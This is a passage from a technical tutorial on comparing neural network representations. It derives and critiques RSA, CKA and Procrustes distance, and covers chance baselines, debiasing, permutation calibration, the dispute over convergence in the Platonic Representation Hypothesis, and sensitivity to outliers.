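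Published RSA scores usually differ from CKA scores because most implementations leave out the centering, and many use rank correlation, which the equivalence does not cover. Williams (2025), in *An Equivalence Between Representational Similarity Analysis and Centered Kernel Alignment*, illustrates the effect of centering with three inputs. A neuron in one network responds with 1, −1 and 0, and a neuron in the other responds with 1, 1 and −2. The responses are uncorrelated and CKA is 0, but the cosine between the uncentered tables of squared distances is 1/3. Distances are never negative, so the cosine between two uncentered tables is nearly always positive.

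### Procrustes distance

Procrustes distance compares the two sets of points directly, by rotating or reflecting one set until it lies as close as possible to the other:

d(X, Y) = min ‖X − YR‖ over all orthogonal matrices R.

This subtraction requires the layers to have the same number of neurons. *Duality of Bures and Shape Distances with Implications for Comparing Neural Representations* (2023) explains that when the numbers differ, one can add columns of zeros to the narrower matrix. This places its points in the larger space without changing the distances between them.

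Peter Schönemann found the best rotation in 1966, and it requires no search:

1. Expand the square: ‖X − YR‖² = ‖X‖² + ‖Y‖² − 2 tr(XᵀYR). Only the last term depends on R, so the best R maximizes tr(XᵀYR).
2. Write XᵀY as USVᵀ, its singular value decomposition. U and V are orthogonal, and S is diagonal with the singular values s₁, s₂, …, none of them negative.
3. Then tr(XᵀYR) = tr(SZ) with Z = VᵀRU. Since Z is orthogonal, none of its diagonal entries exceeds 1, and the trace is at most s₁ + s₂ + ….
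4. The trace reaches this maximum when Z is the identity matrix, which means R = VUᵀ.

The result is

d² = ‖X‖² + ‖Y‖² − 2(s₁ + s₂ + …).

*Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations* (Williams, Kornblith and colleagues, 2021) gives this proof, but the lemma above it prints the rotation as UVᵀ. The correct rotation for implementing the alignment is VUᵀ.

As *Estimating Shape Distances on Neural Representations with Limited Samples* (2023) points out, this distance depends on the overall scale of the activations, while its angular version does not. To remove the scale, one divides each matrix by its norm. The squared distance is then 2 − 2c, where

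c = (s₁ + s₂ + …) / (‖X‖ ‖Y‖).

The normalized distance ranges from 0 to √2, or about 1.41. The number c is the cosine of the angle between the two representations after the best alignment, so arccos(c) is the angular Procrustes distance.

In the running example, every network has a squared norm of 101. The matrix AᵀB has one nonzero entry, 100, so c = 100/101 and the normalized distance between A and B is 0.14. The matrix AᵀC has two singular values of 10, so c = 20/101 and the distance between A and C is 1.27. A is therefore closer to B than to C under Procrustes distance, as it is under CKA, and this ranking contradicts the outputs just as clearly. Replacing CKA with Procrustes distance does not help when the output depends on a weak direction.

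For convolutional layers, the layout of the activation matrix determines what the rotation can mix. With one row per image, the rotation can mix image positions, and Williams and colleagues found that it therefore equates layers whose spatial patterns look entirely different. They recommend rotating only the channels (the outputs of the different filters), which is equivalent to using one row for each position in each image. They also tried shifting one layer's activation maps before aligning them, but the best shifts were usually close to zero.

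### Distances that add up

Procrustes distance is a metric in the mathematical sense. It is zero only when a rotation or reflection can make the two representations identical, it is the same in both directions, and it satisfies the triangle inequality, which means the distance from X to Y is never greater than the distance from X to a third representation W plus the distance from W to Y.

The proof of the triangle inequality uses the fact that two rotations in a row are again a rotation. Let R₁ be the best alignment of W with X, and R₂ the best alignment of Y with W. Applying R₂ and then R₁ to Y is one possible alignment of Y with X, though perhaps not the best, so

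d(X, Y) ≤ ‖X − YR₂R₁‖ ≤ ‖X − WR₁‖ + ‖WR₁ − YR₂R₁‖ = d(X, W) + d(W, Y).

The second inequality is the ordinary one for straight-line distances. The final equality holds because R₁ changes no lengths.

Researchers often turn CKA into a distance by subtracting it from 1, but the result does not satisfy the triangle inequality. In the running example, 1 − CKA is 0.0001 for A and B, 0.9800 for A and C, and 0.9900 for B and C. The distances from B to A and from A to C add up to 0.9801, which is less than the distance of 0.9900 from B to C.

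The inequality fails because CKA is a cosine, and 1 minus the cosine of a small angle grows with the square of the angle. Halving a small angle cuts this value to about a quarter, so the two halves add up to only about half the original value. The angles do satisfy the inequality, and Williams and colleagues therefore recommend arccos(CKA), which is a metric. For the same three pairs it gives 0.8, 88.9 and 89.4 degrees. *Centered Kernel Distance* (Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues, 2026) studies another metric related to CKA, the distance between the centered Gram matrices without dividing them by their norms.

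The triangle inequality matters when comparing many models at once. If two models are each close to a third, a clustering algorithm may group all three, but only the triangle inequality guarantees that the first two are reasonably close to each other. In 2021, Williams and colleagues counted violations in two collections using 1 − c, the cosine version of Procrustes distance. Among 48 regions of the mouse brain, 17 of 1,128 pairs violated the inequality when combined with at least one other region. In the first layer of networks from NAS-Bench-101, a large collection of image classifiers with different architectures, 10,128 of 100,000 sampled pairs did. RSA with rank correlation produced 14 violations among the brain regions. Williams and colleagues did not count violations for 1 − CKA.

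Taking the arccosine of c does not change how pairs rank by similarity, but it can change the result of any method that adds or averages distances. When Williams and colleagues clustered the brain regions with 1 − c and then with the corresponding angle, the two trees were about 85 percent similar. The conversion takes one line of code, so there is little reason to omit it.

A metric also makes it easier to represent networks as points in a coordinate space. In the same 2021 work, about 20 coordinates per network were enough to reproduce 95 percent of the angular Procrustes distances to within roughly 5 percent for the brain data and 10 percent for NAS-Bench-101. Two coordinates distorted the distances badly, so a two-dimensional plot of networks can be misleading even when the underlying distances are sound. The coordinates also predicted the networks' test accuracy moderately well, even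 when computed from the first layer, which has the same design in every network.

### How much small directions count

Both measures depend on XᵀY, but CKA adds up its squared singular values, while Procrustes distance adds up the singular values themselves. Cloos, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains*, worked out the consequence by replacing one principal component of a representation with noise of the same variance. If the component has variance λₖ, then approximately

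CKA falls by λₖ² / Σᵢλᵢ², and c falls by λₖ / Σᵢλᵢ.

These formulas closely matched the scores they computed for five sets of recordings from nonhuman primates. Normalized Procrustes distance is even more sensitive to small components than c, because it equals √(2 − 2c), and the square root enlarges small differences. For a representation with two components, replacing the smaller one with an unrelated pattern gives:

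| Share of variance in the replaced component | CKA | c | Normalized Procrustes distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 10 percent | 0.988 | 0.90 | 0.45 |
| 1 percent | 0.9999 | 0.99 | 0.14 |

Networks A and B are almost exactly the case in the last row.

The difference is greatest when much of the variance is spread over many small components. Suppose two networks share one large component that carries half of each network's variance. In each network, the other half is spread evenly over 100 components that are unrelated to the other network's. CKA is 0.25 / 0.2525, or 0.99, even though half the variance is unrelated. For the same pair, c is 0.5 and the normalized Procrustes distance is 1.00.

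Cloos and colleagues also started from random data and adjusted it to increase its similarity to a neural recording. When they maximized CKA, the data matched the recording's low-variance components only at scores close to 1. When they maximized the angular Procrustes score, which ranges from 0 to 1 (identical shapes), the data matched those components at much lower scores. For recordings from one region of the frontal cortex, the data reached CKA scores near 1 while a classifier still could not decode the monkey's current task from it as accurately as from the recording.

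In a further test on one of the recordings, a high angular Procrustes score implied a high CKA score, but not vice versa. Procrustes distance is therefore the stricter measure. But the experiments did not yield a general threshold for either measure. An angular Procrustes score of about 0.5 was enough to recover most of the task information in one data set, while another required more than 0.8.

Procrustes distance's greater sensitivity to low-variance directions is not always an advantage. If those directions are noise, the distance can be large between two networks that have no important differences. Choosing between CKA and Procrustes distance requires some idea of whether the low-variance directions matter in the networks being compared.

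### What the scores say about a linear decoder

Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024), in *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information*, show that CKA measures how well linear readouts from two layers agree, on average over random tasks. This makes a CKA score easier to interpret because it relates the score to something one could do with the representations.

A task here is a vector z with one target value per input. The readout is a weighted sum of neurons, Xw, with weights w chosen to maximize the inner product of z and Xw, minus a penalty on the squared weights. The best weights are proportional to Xᵀz, so the readout is proportional to XXᵀz. The other network's readout is likewise proportional to YYᵀz, so their inner product is proportional to zᵀXXᵀYYᵀz. If the target values for different inputs are uncorrelated and have equal variance, the average over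 tasks is proportional to tr(XXᵀYYᵀ), the numerator of CKA. Dividing by the geometric mean of the corresponding averages for each network with itself gives CKA.

Penalizing the size of the readout instead of the weights gives a different index, the mean of the squared canonical correlations from CCA. Amplifying a weak signal requires large weights, which are penalized in CKA but not in CCA. Combining both penalties gives ridge regression, a form of linear regression that discourages large weights. Almudévar and Ortega also interpret CKA, RSA and Procrustes distance as estimates of the information that a decoder of limited capacity can use.

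This explains why CKA is low for A and C even though a linear decoder can extract the same information from both. When the target is u1 + u2, the readout from A is 100·u1 + u2 and the one from C is u1 + 100·u2. Because the decoder has not corrected for the strength of each pattern, the two readouts are almost perpendicular.

Another limitation is that the random tasks assign an unrelated target value to each input, whereas in most real tasks similar inputs tend to have similar answers. Harvey and colleagues suggest comparing the readouts for one chosen target when there is a specific hypothesis. In the running example, the natural choice is u2, which has the same signs as A's outputs. The readouts from A and C are then u2 and 100·u2, which agree perfectly up to scale, while the readout from B is zero. This target therefore ranks the pairs correctly, which the average over random targets did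 not.

Procrustes distance does not equal an average of this kind, but it limits one. Scale each Gram matrix so that its diagonal sums to 1, and let D² be the average squared difference between the two networks' readouts. With d as the normalized Procrustes distance, Harvey and colleagues proved that

d⁴ / p ≤ D² ≤ (4d² − d⁴) / p.

Here p is the participation ratio of the difference between the two scaled Gram matrices, which estimates how many directions that difference occupies. It is the square of the sum of the difference's absolute eigenvalues, divided by the sum of their squares, and is at least 2.

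A small Procrustes distance therefore guarantees that the readouts differ little on average. The converse holds only when p is small. Two networks that each spread their variance evenly over 100 directions, with none in common, have the largest possible Procrustes distance, 1.41, but D is only 0.14 because each readout is small. CKA divides by the size of the readouts, so it avoids this weakness and gives the two networks a score of 0.

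### Invariances and blind spots

Centering makes every index in the table invariant to adding a constant to a neuron's activations. The second column lists the other changes that don't affect each index.

| Index | Invariant to | Little or no effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| Mean CCA | any invertible linear map | the amount of variance in each direction |
| SVCCA | rotation, reflection, overall scale | directions below the variance threshold, and differences in variance among the rest |
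| PWCCA | reordering of neurons, overall scale | the distribution of variance in the layer that does not supply the weights |
| Linear CKA, or RSA with centered squared distances | rotation, reflection, overall scale | directions with little variance, even if there are many |
| RBF CKA | rotation, reflection, and overall scale if the bandwidth follows the median distance | differences between distances far above the bandwidth |
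| Procrustes distance | rotation, reflection | the orientation of the points |
| Normalized or angular Procrustes distance | rotation, reflection, overall scale | the orientation and overall size of the set of points |

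## Choosing the inputs and correcting for chance similarity

Two networks with nothing in common still get a CKA score above zero, and the score is close to 1 if the layers are wide and the inputs few. An index's null baseline is the average score it gives to unrelated representations. For CKA, this baseline depends on the number of inputs, the width of the layers and how evenly the variance is spread over directions. A score of 0.8 can therefore mean strong similarity in one comparison and none in another. Good corrections for the baseline exist, but they don't correct for the choice of inputs, which can also raise or lower a score.

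### What unrelated activations score

Suppose X and Y each have n rows and d columns, and every entry is an independent draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The second form of CKA, ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖), then has a simple approximate value:

1. Each entry of XᵀY is a sum of n products of unrelated numbers. Its average is 0, but its average square is n. There are d² entries, so ‖XᵀY‖² is about nd².
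2. Each of the d diagonal entries of XᵀX is a sum of n squares, with an average square of n² + 2n. Each of the d(d − 1) other entries has an average square of n. Together they make ‖XᵀX‖² about nd(n + d + 1).
3. The same holds for ‖YᵀY‖², so the denominator is also about nd(n + d + 1).

Dividing gives

CKA ≈ d / (n + d + 1).

Centering the columns replaces n with n − 1, which barely changes the result. In *From Representations to Computational Trajectories*, Tang, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured a CKA of 0.976 between two random matrices with 200 inputs and 8,192 neurons. The formula also gives 0.976 (8,192 / 8,393). They chose these sizes because some methods for detecting copied language models rely on CKA, including one that uses 200 inputs.

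| Neurons in each layer | 200 inputs | 1,000 inputs | 10,000 inputs | 100,000 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 768 | 0.79 | 0.43 | 0.07 | 0.01 |
| 4,096 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.29 | 0.04 |
| 8,192 | 0.98 | 0.89 | 0.45 | 0.08 |

For layers of unequal width, the approximation becomes √(d₁ / (n + d₁ + 1)) · √(d₂ / (n + d₂ + 1)). Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, give an equivalent formula and show how this bias affects comparisons with brains. They compared the layers of two image classifiers with recordings from people looking at the same pictures, using 720 images for functional MRI and 1,854 for magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures the brain's magnetic fields. CKA rose across the layers of both classifiers, and it rose in the same way after they shuffled the recordings so that no brain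 response was paired with the right picture. For MEG, the shuffled and unshuffled scores were equal. Without the shuffled control, one would have concluded that these layers resemble the visual cortex.

Real activations are less evenly spread over directions than random numbers, and their baseline is usually lower than the table suggests. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, give the exact average of CKA over all ways of shuffling one network's inputs. The derivation is short. After averaging over all orders, every diagonal entry of Y's centered Gram matrix is the same, every other entry is the same, and the rows still sum to zero. The only matrix with these properties and the right trace is tr(YYᵀ)/(n − 1) times the matrix that centers the columns. Its overlap with XXᵀ is tr(XXᵀ) tr(YYᵀ)/(n − 1), and dividing by the two norms gives

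baseline = √(p₁p₂) / (n − 1),

where p₁ and p₂ are the participation ratios of the two representations, (Σλ)² / Σλ² for the variances λ of their principal components. Two layers of 4,096 neurons with a participation ratio of 20 have a baseline of only 0.02 at 1,000 inputs, against 0.80 for random numbers. Width therefore matters only insofar as a layer uses it.

In the running example, every network has a participation ratio of 101² / 10,001, or 1.02. With four inputs, the baseline is 1.02 / 3 = 0.34. Networks A and C agree on every output, but their CKA of 0.02 is lower than the average we would expect for two unrelated networks of this shape.

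### Leaving out the diagonal

The diagonal of the Gram matrix causes the inflation. A diagonal entry is an input's inner product with itself, which is positive in every network. When CKA multiplies matching entries, the diagonal contributes n positive products even if the networks are unrelated, while the off-diagonal products are positive about as often as negative and largely cancel. In a wide random layer, the responses to different inputs are also nearly perpendicular. Both Gram matrices are then nearly diagonal, so they look alike even if the networks are unrelated.

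Debiased CKA leaves these entries out. Let K and L be the two Gram matrices, K̃ and L̃ the same matrices with zeros on the diagonal, and 1 a column of ones. The overlap of K and L becomes

H(K, L) = [tr(K̃L̃) + (1ᵀK̃1)(1ᵀL̃1) / ((n − 1)(n − 2)) − 2 · 1ᵀK̃L̃1 / (n − 2)] / (n(n − 3)),

and debiased CKA is H(K, L) / √(H(K, K) · H(L, L)). The term tr(K̃L̃) adds up the products for pairs of different inputs. The other two terms do the centering. They are necessary because one cannot simply center the Gram matrices and then delete the diagonal. Centering subtracts row means that include the diagonal, so part of it would remain in every other entry.

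For the random matrices with 200 inputs and 8,192 neurons, debiasing lowered the score from 0.976 to 0.001. In the brain comparison, Murphy and colleagues found debiased scores of zero for shuffled and random data, a small positive score for functional MRI, and no positive score for MEG. Debiased scores can be negative, which means there is less overlap than chance produces on average.

If we shuffle one network's inputs, debiased CKA averages exactly zero, whatever the networks' width. Shi and colleagues prove that its average square is 2 / (n(n − 3)) for n inputs, so with 200 inputs, chance scores typically lie within about 0.007 of zero.

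Debiasing also matters for networks that do have something in common. If two layers of random activations share part of their signal, so that their CKA would be r with unlimited inputs, the same counting as above gives a score of about (rn + d) / (n + d) for n inputs. With r = 0.25, 200 inputs and 8,192 neurons, this is 0.982, while unrelated layers score 0.976, so both pairs would look very similar even though only one shares any signal.

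Debiasing cannot make up for too few inputs. In the running example, debiased CKA is 0.9998 for A and B and −0.48 for A and C. With four inputs, the typical size of a chance score is √(2/4), or 0.71, so neither score is strong evidence of how similar the pair is.

In neuroscience, the neurons are a sample, as the inputs are, because electrodes reach only a few of the cells in a region. *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features* (Chun, Canatar and colleagues, 2025) addresses this. Xiong and colleagues explain that the overlap of a representation with itself, which appears in CKA's denominator, includes each neuron's comparison with itself, and that the remedy is to skip those comparisons also. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* tests this estimator on artificial data with independent columns. When the representations shared a signal,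 the estimator stayed near its maximum at every width, far above debiased CKA. This is probably not a defect, because an estimator that treats neurons as a sample averages away noise that differs from neuron to neuron, while debiased CKA counts that noise as part of the representation. For an artificial network, where the whole layer is available, debiased CKA is usually the right choice.

### Shuffling the inputs

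Debiased CKA is specific to CKA. A permutation baseline works for any index, including Procrustes distance once it has been turned into a similarity score. It measures how high the index scores when the rows of the two matrices no longer correspond. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* sets out the procedure:

1. Compute the score s with the inputs in the correct order.
2. Shuffle the rows of one activation matrix, leave the other as it is, and compute the score again. Repeat this K times.
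3. Pool s with the K shuffled scores, sort them, and read off the threshold τ that 95 percent of them do not exceed. With K = 200, this is the 191st smallest of 201 scores.
4. Compute a p-value, which is 1 plus the number of shuffled scores at least as high as s, divided by K + 1.
5. Compute the calibrated score, (s − τ) / (1 − τ), and set it to zero if it is negative.

Identical representations still score 1, and anything below the threshold τ scores 0. In the example with a true similarity of 0.25, s is 0.982 and τ is about 0.976, so the calibrated score is (0.982 − 0.976) / (1 − 0.976) = 0.25. This explains why the calibrated scores in the paper's simulations closely match debiased CKA.

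The paper recommends at least 200 shuffles. Thresholds stabilized after about 50, and calibrated scores after 100 to 200. Shuffling adds little computation for CKA, because it only rearranges an existing Gram matrix. On an old consumer graphics card, 200 shuffles took 20 milliseconds per pair of layers. Procrustes distance is slower, since every shuffle requires a new singular value decomposition.

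Some indices need the correction more than others. In simulations with unrelated data, CKA and Procrustes similarity rose with width, while RSA with rank correlation stayed near zero. RSA compares only distances between different inputs, so it already excludes the diagonal.

The running example also shows why to report the p-value with the score. There are 24 ways to order four inputs. Eight of them, including the correct one, give A and B a CKA of at least 0.9999, so the exact p-value is 1/3. The high score therefore provides no evidence that the two networks are related.

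### Reporting the best of many layer pairs

Researchers often do not know which layer of one model corresponds to which layer of another, so they compare all pairs and report the highest score. For two models with 32 layers each, that is the highest of 1,024 scores. The highest of many chance scores is above their average and tends to rise with the number of pairs, so deeper models can appear more similar to any model they are compared with. If chance scores scatter around a common mean with spread σ, the expected maximum over M pairs exceeds that mean by at most a constant times σ√(log M).

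*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* shows that the highest CKA between two models' layers can rise with the number of layers even when the models are unrelated. It used artificial models whose layers were unrelated random matrices, each with eight times as many neurons as inputs, and the highest CKA rose as the number of layers grew from 2 to 128. Calibrating each pair of layers separately and then taking the maximum did not remove the rise. To correct for it, one shuffles the inputs of one model, using the same order for all its layers, computes the similarity of every pair of layers, and keeps the maximum. Repeating this gives a distribution of chance maxima, and the observed maximum must exceed a threshold taken from that distribution.

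Real layers differ in their baselines, which makes searching for the best-matching pair a bigger problem for CKA. In four families of language models, Shi and colleagues found that the threshold for the maximum similarity closely follows the highest baseline of any layer pair. A single layer with a high participation ratio can therefore set the threshold for the whole model, even if the best match is between other layers.

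### The dispute over convergence

These corrections have changed the evidence for the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which Huh, Cheung and colleagues proposed in 2024. The hypothesis is that networks trained on different data, and even on images and text, converge on a common representation as they become more capable. The original evidence was that similarity between vision and language models rises with the models' capability.

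*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* repeats the analysis with permutation baselines. It compares 12 language models with 17 vision models (204 pairs) on 1,024 Wikipedia images and their captions. Layers have between 0.19 and 8 times as many neurons as there are inputs, so the larger models have high baselines. Besides the usual indices, the paper tests nearest-neighbor overlap, which finds each input's k nearest neighbors in each network and computes the share that the two lists have in common. Its baseline is k/(n − 1) at any layer width, or about 0.01 here for k = 10. The table shows how strongly each score correlates with the language model's capability.

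| Index | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| RBF CKA | 0.83 | 0.35 |
| Debiased CKA | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Procrustes similarity | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Nearest-neighbor overlap, k = 10 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Nearest-neighbor overlap, k = 100 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

The paper concludes that models converge on which inputs are neighbors but not on the overall geometry, and calls this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis. All 204 pairs still scored significantly above chance on both kinds of index, so the finding is about how similarity changes with capability, not whether vision and language models have anything in common. The correlation of 0.45, though much weaker than 0.86, is also not zero.

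There was weaker evidence for the further claim that inputs have the same neighbors in different models but not at the same distances. RBF CKA with a very small bandwidth showed no similarity above chance for most model pairs. But at such a bandwidth, the index is near 1 for any two networks, with or without shuffling.

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* tests the claim about distances more directly. It counts a shared neighbor in full only if both networks place it at a similar distance, after scaling. As the required agreement became stricter, the score fell to 39 percent of its original value and then to 6 percent, and the trend with model size flattened. The paper also challenges the idea that convergence is local, because the overlap between minimum spanning trees, the shortest sets of links that connect all inputs, rises with model size just as neighbor overlap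 does. This does not show shared structure on a larger scale, because the trees are built mainly from nearest neighbors. Shi and colleagues proved that every such tree contains the link from each input to its nearest neighbor, and they found that these links make up about 88 percent of what two trees share.

Their more serious objection concerns CKA. They computed the trend with model size within four families of language models, using the maximum over layer pairs:

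| Family | Parameters | CKA trend before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.56 to 7.1 billion | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 7 to 30 billion | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 3 to 13 billion | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 70 million to 6.9 billion | 0.93 | 0.89 |

The trend disappeared or reversed where the highest baseline grew at least as fast as the score. It persisted in Pythia, where the score grew about four times as fast as the threshold. When the researchers fixed the layer in advance, in the middle or at the end of the network, the calibrated trend kept its direction in all four families. They conclude that global convergence remains an open question.

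Their own results are fragile too. Two of the families have only three models each, too few for any trend to be statistically significant. For LLaMA-1, they expected the trend to persist when they calibrated each layer pair before taking the maximum, but it reversed to −0.88. How the activations are prepared can also matter more than the calibration. At the middle layers of BLOOMZ, the trends were 0.70 for CKA and 0.84 for neighbor overlap when extreme activations were clipped, as Huh and colleagues had done. Without clipping, they were −1.00 and −0.92.

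The two papers also disagree about debiased CKA. Its baseline is already zero, so calibration should hardly change it, and in the four families calibration changed its trend by at most 0.06. In the earlier analysis, the trend fell from 0.65 to −0.01. That analysis correlated scores with capability across all families at once, which may explain part of the difference, but nobody has reconciled the two results. The agreement on neighbors is the best-supported part of the convergence claim. Whether the overall geometry converges depends on choices about layers and preprocessing that neither side has justified independently.

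Neighbor overlap also depends on the number of inputs, n. With k fixed at 10, the median overlap between vision and language models fell from 0.091 with 256 images to 0.0085 with 16,384. With more images, each image's nearest neighbors are closer to it, so the index depends on finer distinctions. Overlap stayed nearly constant when k grew in proportion to n. Neighbor overlaps from input sets of different sizes are therefore comparable only when k/n is the same.

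### A distance with an unbiased estimator

Debiased CKA is not strictly unbiased, despite its name. The numerator is right on average, and so is each quantity under the square root, but a ratio of such estimates is not. Xiong and colleagues prove that no unbiased estimator of CKA exists, nor one of the squared Procrustes distance. They propose to use the centered kernel distance instead. Its square is the average, over all pairs of inputs, of

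(K̄ᵢⱼ / d₁ − L̄ᵢⱼ / d₂)²,

where K̄ and L̄ are the centered Gram matrices. Expanding the square gives the overlap of the first representation with itself, plus that of the second with itself, minus twice the overlap between them. Each is an average that one can estimate without bias, and so is their sum. The estimator uses the formula without the diagonal for the overlap between the two networks. For the overlaps of each network with itself, it also leaves out comparisons of a neuron with itself.

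How quickly the error shrinks depends on ε = 1/n + 1/d₁ + 1/d₂, where d₁ and d₂ now count the neurons sampled from each network. The variance of the estimated squared distance is at most a constant times

D²ε + ε²,

where D is the true distance. For clearly different networks the variance shrinks in proportion to ε, and for nearly identical ones in proportion to ε², which is much faster. With 1,000 inputs and 4,096 neurons on each side, ε is 0.0015. Doubling the inputs reduces it to 0.0010, while doubling the neurons in both networks reduces it only to 0.0012. The dimension of the input space does not appear in the rate, so natural images do not require exponentially more samples than simple stimuli.

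The bound is more useful for planning than for error bars, since its constant is not sharp. For error bars, Xiong and colleagues recommend resampling inputs and neurons together. When the distance is close to zero, resampling becomes unreliable, and they suggest a permutation test instead.

The distance lacks CKA's normalization, so doubling all of one network's activations changes it. It also has no upper limit that would mark two networks as completely different. These are practical drawbacks for comparing trained models, but the distance is suitable when scale is meaningful, as with firing rates, or when comparisons across many pairs need distances that satisfy the triangle inequality.

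### When the inputs make networks look alike

Shuffling shows whether two networks respond to the same inputs in related ways, but not why they do. If half of the inputs are photographs of snow and half are photographs of forests, almost any network will separate them, trained or not. CKA between two such networks will be high and far above the shuffled baseline, reflecting a real similarity that comes from the inputs.

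In *Deconfounded representation similarity for comparison of neural networks* (2022), Cui, Kumar and colleagues proposed a correction that *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* describes as removing the effect of shared input statistics by regression. The method predicts each network's table of similarities from the similarities among the raw inputs, then compares only the residuals. This requires a way to measure similarity between raw inputs. Comparing pixels is a crude way to do this for images, and there is no obvious way for text.

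A simpler check is to compare untrained networks. Tang and colleagues gave seven language models new random weights and ran them on 200 questions. Debiased CKA between the models still averaged 0.46, compared with 0.69 for the trained models. Shared inputs and similar architectures can explain the 0.46, but chance similarity cannot, since debiasing removes it. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* found a calibrated score of zero for pairs of unrelated random networks, but their inputs were random noise, which has no groups or themes to preserve.

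The input set also affects which models appear similar. Ciernik and colleagues (2025), in *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets*, computed linear CKA for all pairs of 64 vision models on 23 image datasets, then correlated the scores between datasets. Pairs with very high or very low average similarity kept their scores across datasets, while those in the middle varied most. The training objective affected this consistency more than architecture or size did. Similarities among self-supervised models, which learn from images without labels, carried over to other datasets better than those among models trained on labels or captions. A ranking of supervised models by similarity may therefore hold only for the dataset that produced it. This gives some support to Khaous and Wisniewski's complaint that researchers neglect the inputs.

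Inputs can also make equivalent networks look different. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth (2026), in *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses*, describe a layer of four ReLU neurons that encodes a direction on a circle. The neurons' preferred directions are 90 degrees apart, and each neuron's response falls with the cosine of the angle from its preferred direction until it reaches zero. Rotating all four preferred directions together doesn't change how well a suitably adjusted readout can perform on any task that treats all directions alike.

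Turning the neurons' preferred directions changes the Gram matrix. For example, the inputs might be the directions 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees. If the neurons prefer exactly these directions, each input activates one neuron, and the inner product of any two inputs is 0. After the neurons are turned by 45 degrees, each input activates two of them equally, and neighboring inputs have an inner product of 0.5. CKA between the two versions is 0.82. The shuffled baseline is also 0.82, because all pairs of inputs are equally different in the first version, so shuffling them changes nothing. The calibrated score is therefore zero, even though the two codes are equally good. With inputs spread evenly around the whole circle, CKA rises to about 0.94.

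Procrustes distance is also nonzero, because rotating the activations cannot remove the difference. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth found the same effect in networks trained on images and showed that continued training can make a code drift in this way while its function stays the same. Denser inputs reduce the problem in the circle example but do not eliminate it. The difference between the codes may matter if the task distinguishes certain directions, as reading distinguishes upright letters from rotated ones.

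### How many inputs, and which baseline

The participation ratio, computed for both layers on a pilot set, gives a starting point for choosing n. The geometric mean of the two ratios, divided by n − 1, is the baseline to compare with the differences in CKA that one hopes to interpret. If the participation ratio is 50 in both layers, the baseline is 0.05 with 1,000 inputs and 0.01 with 5,000. The ratio tends to rise as inputs are added, so it needs recomputing at the final n.

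With debiased CKA and at least a few hundred inputs, chance similarity is a smaller concern than whether the inputs represent the range one wants to make claims about. Ciernik and colleagues found that 10,000 diverse images were enough to estimate linear CKA accurately for a dataset the size of ImageNet, which has more than a million. Narrower questions need fewer images. Splitting the inputs into separate subsets and computing the score on each shows how much it varies. Repeating the comparison on a different kind of input is even more informative.

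All these calculations assume that the rows are independent, which fails when each row is a token. Tokens from the same prompt resemble each other, so 100,000 tokens from 200 prompts are equivalent to far fewer than 100,000 independent inputs. Debiasing removes each token's comparison with itself but not its comparisons with other tokens in the same prompt. Shuffling individual tokens breaks up the prompts, which makes the baseline too low. It is better to shuffle whole prompts of equal length or to use one row per prompt.

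For a single pair of layers chosen in advance, debiased CKA is the simplest score to report, together with n and the number of neurons. An index without a debiased version needs the permutation baseline, and so does any maximum over layers. But two networks that process the same meaningful inputs will nearly always exceed this baseline, as all 204 pairs of vision and language models did. A claim that training made two networks similar should be tested against a baseline of untrained copies with the same architectures and inputs.

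## Scores decided by a few inputs or a few directions

Even with plenty of inputs and a proper baseline, a single input out of 10,000 can determine a CKA score. Because high-variance directions dominate CKA, one input far from the others, or one neuron with very large activations, can outweigh the rest of both networks' activations. The score falls toward 0 if only one network has the outlier and rises toward 1 if both do.

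### Moving part of the inputs

Davari and colleagues proved in 2022 what happens to CKA when some inputs move away from the others. Take a centered activation matrix X with n inputs. Leave a share ρ of the inputs in place and move all the others by a distance a along one direction v, where v has length 1. Call the result Y. As a grows,

CKA(X, Y) → ρ/(1 − ρ) · ‖m‖²/ℓ² · √p.

Here m is the average response in X to the inputs that stay in place, ℓ² is the average squared length of all the responses in X, and p is the participation ratio of X.

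The original proof works through the Gram matrix entry by entry, but a shorter proof exists. Let t be a column with 1 for each moved input and 0 for every other, minus its mean. After centering, Y = X + a·tvᵀ.

1. As a grows, the term a²ttᵀ outgrows everything else in YYᵀ. CKA ignores overall scale, so it tends to ⟨XXᵀ, ttᵀ⟩ / (‖XXᵀ‖ ‖ttᵀ‖), which equals ‖Xᵀt‖² / (‖XXᵀ‖ ‖t‖²).
2. Xᵀt is the sum of the responses to the moved inputs. All the responses in X sum to zero, so this is minus the sum over the inputs that stayed, or −nρm. Its squared length is n²ρ²‖m‖².
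3. The squared length of t is nρ(1 − ρ).
4. The trace of XXᵀ is nℓ², and p is the square of this trace divided by ‖XXᵀ‖². Hence ‖XXᵀ‖ = nℓ²/√p.

Substituting steps 2 to 4 into step 1 gives the theorem.

After centering, shifting one group to the right is the same as shifting the other to the left. The formula therefore also covers a single outlier, with ρ = 1/n and m equal to that input's original response. With 10,000 inputs, a participation ratio of 25, and an outlier whose original response had average length (‖m‖²/ℓ² = 1), the limit is about 0.0001 × 1 × 5 = 0.0005, even though the two matrices differ in only one row before centering.

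The limit does not tell us how far the outlier has to move. If the other inputs do not vary along v, the same algebra gives approximately

CKA ≈ 1/√(1 + g²), with g = a²√p / (nℓ²).

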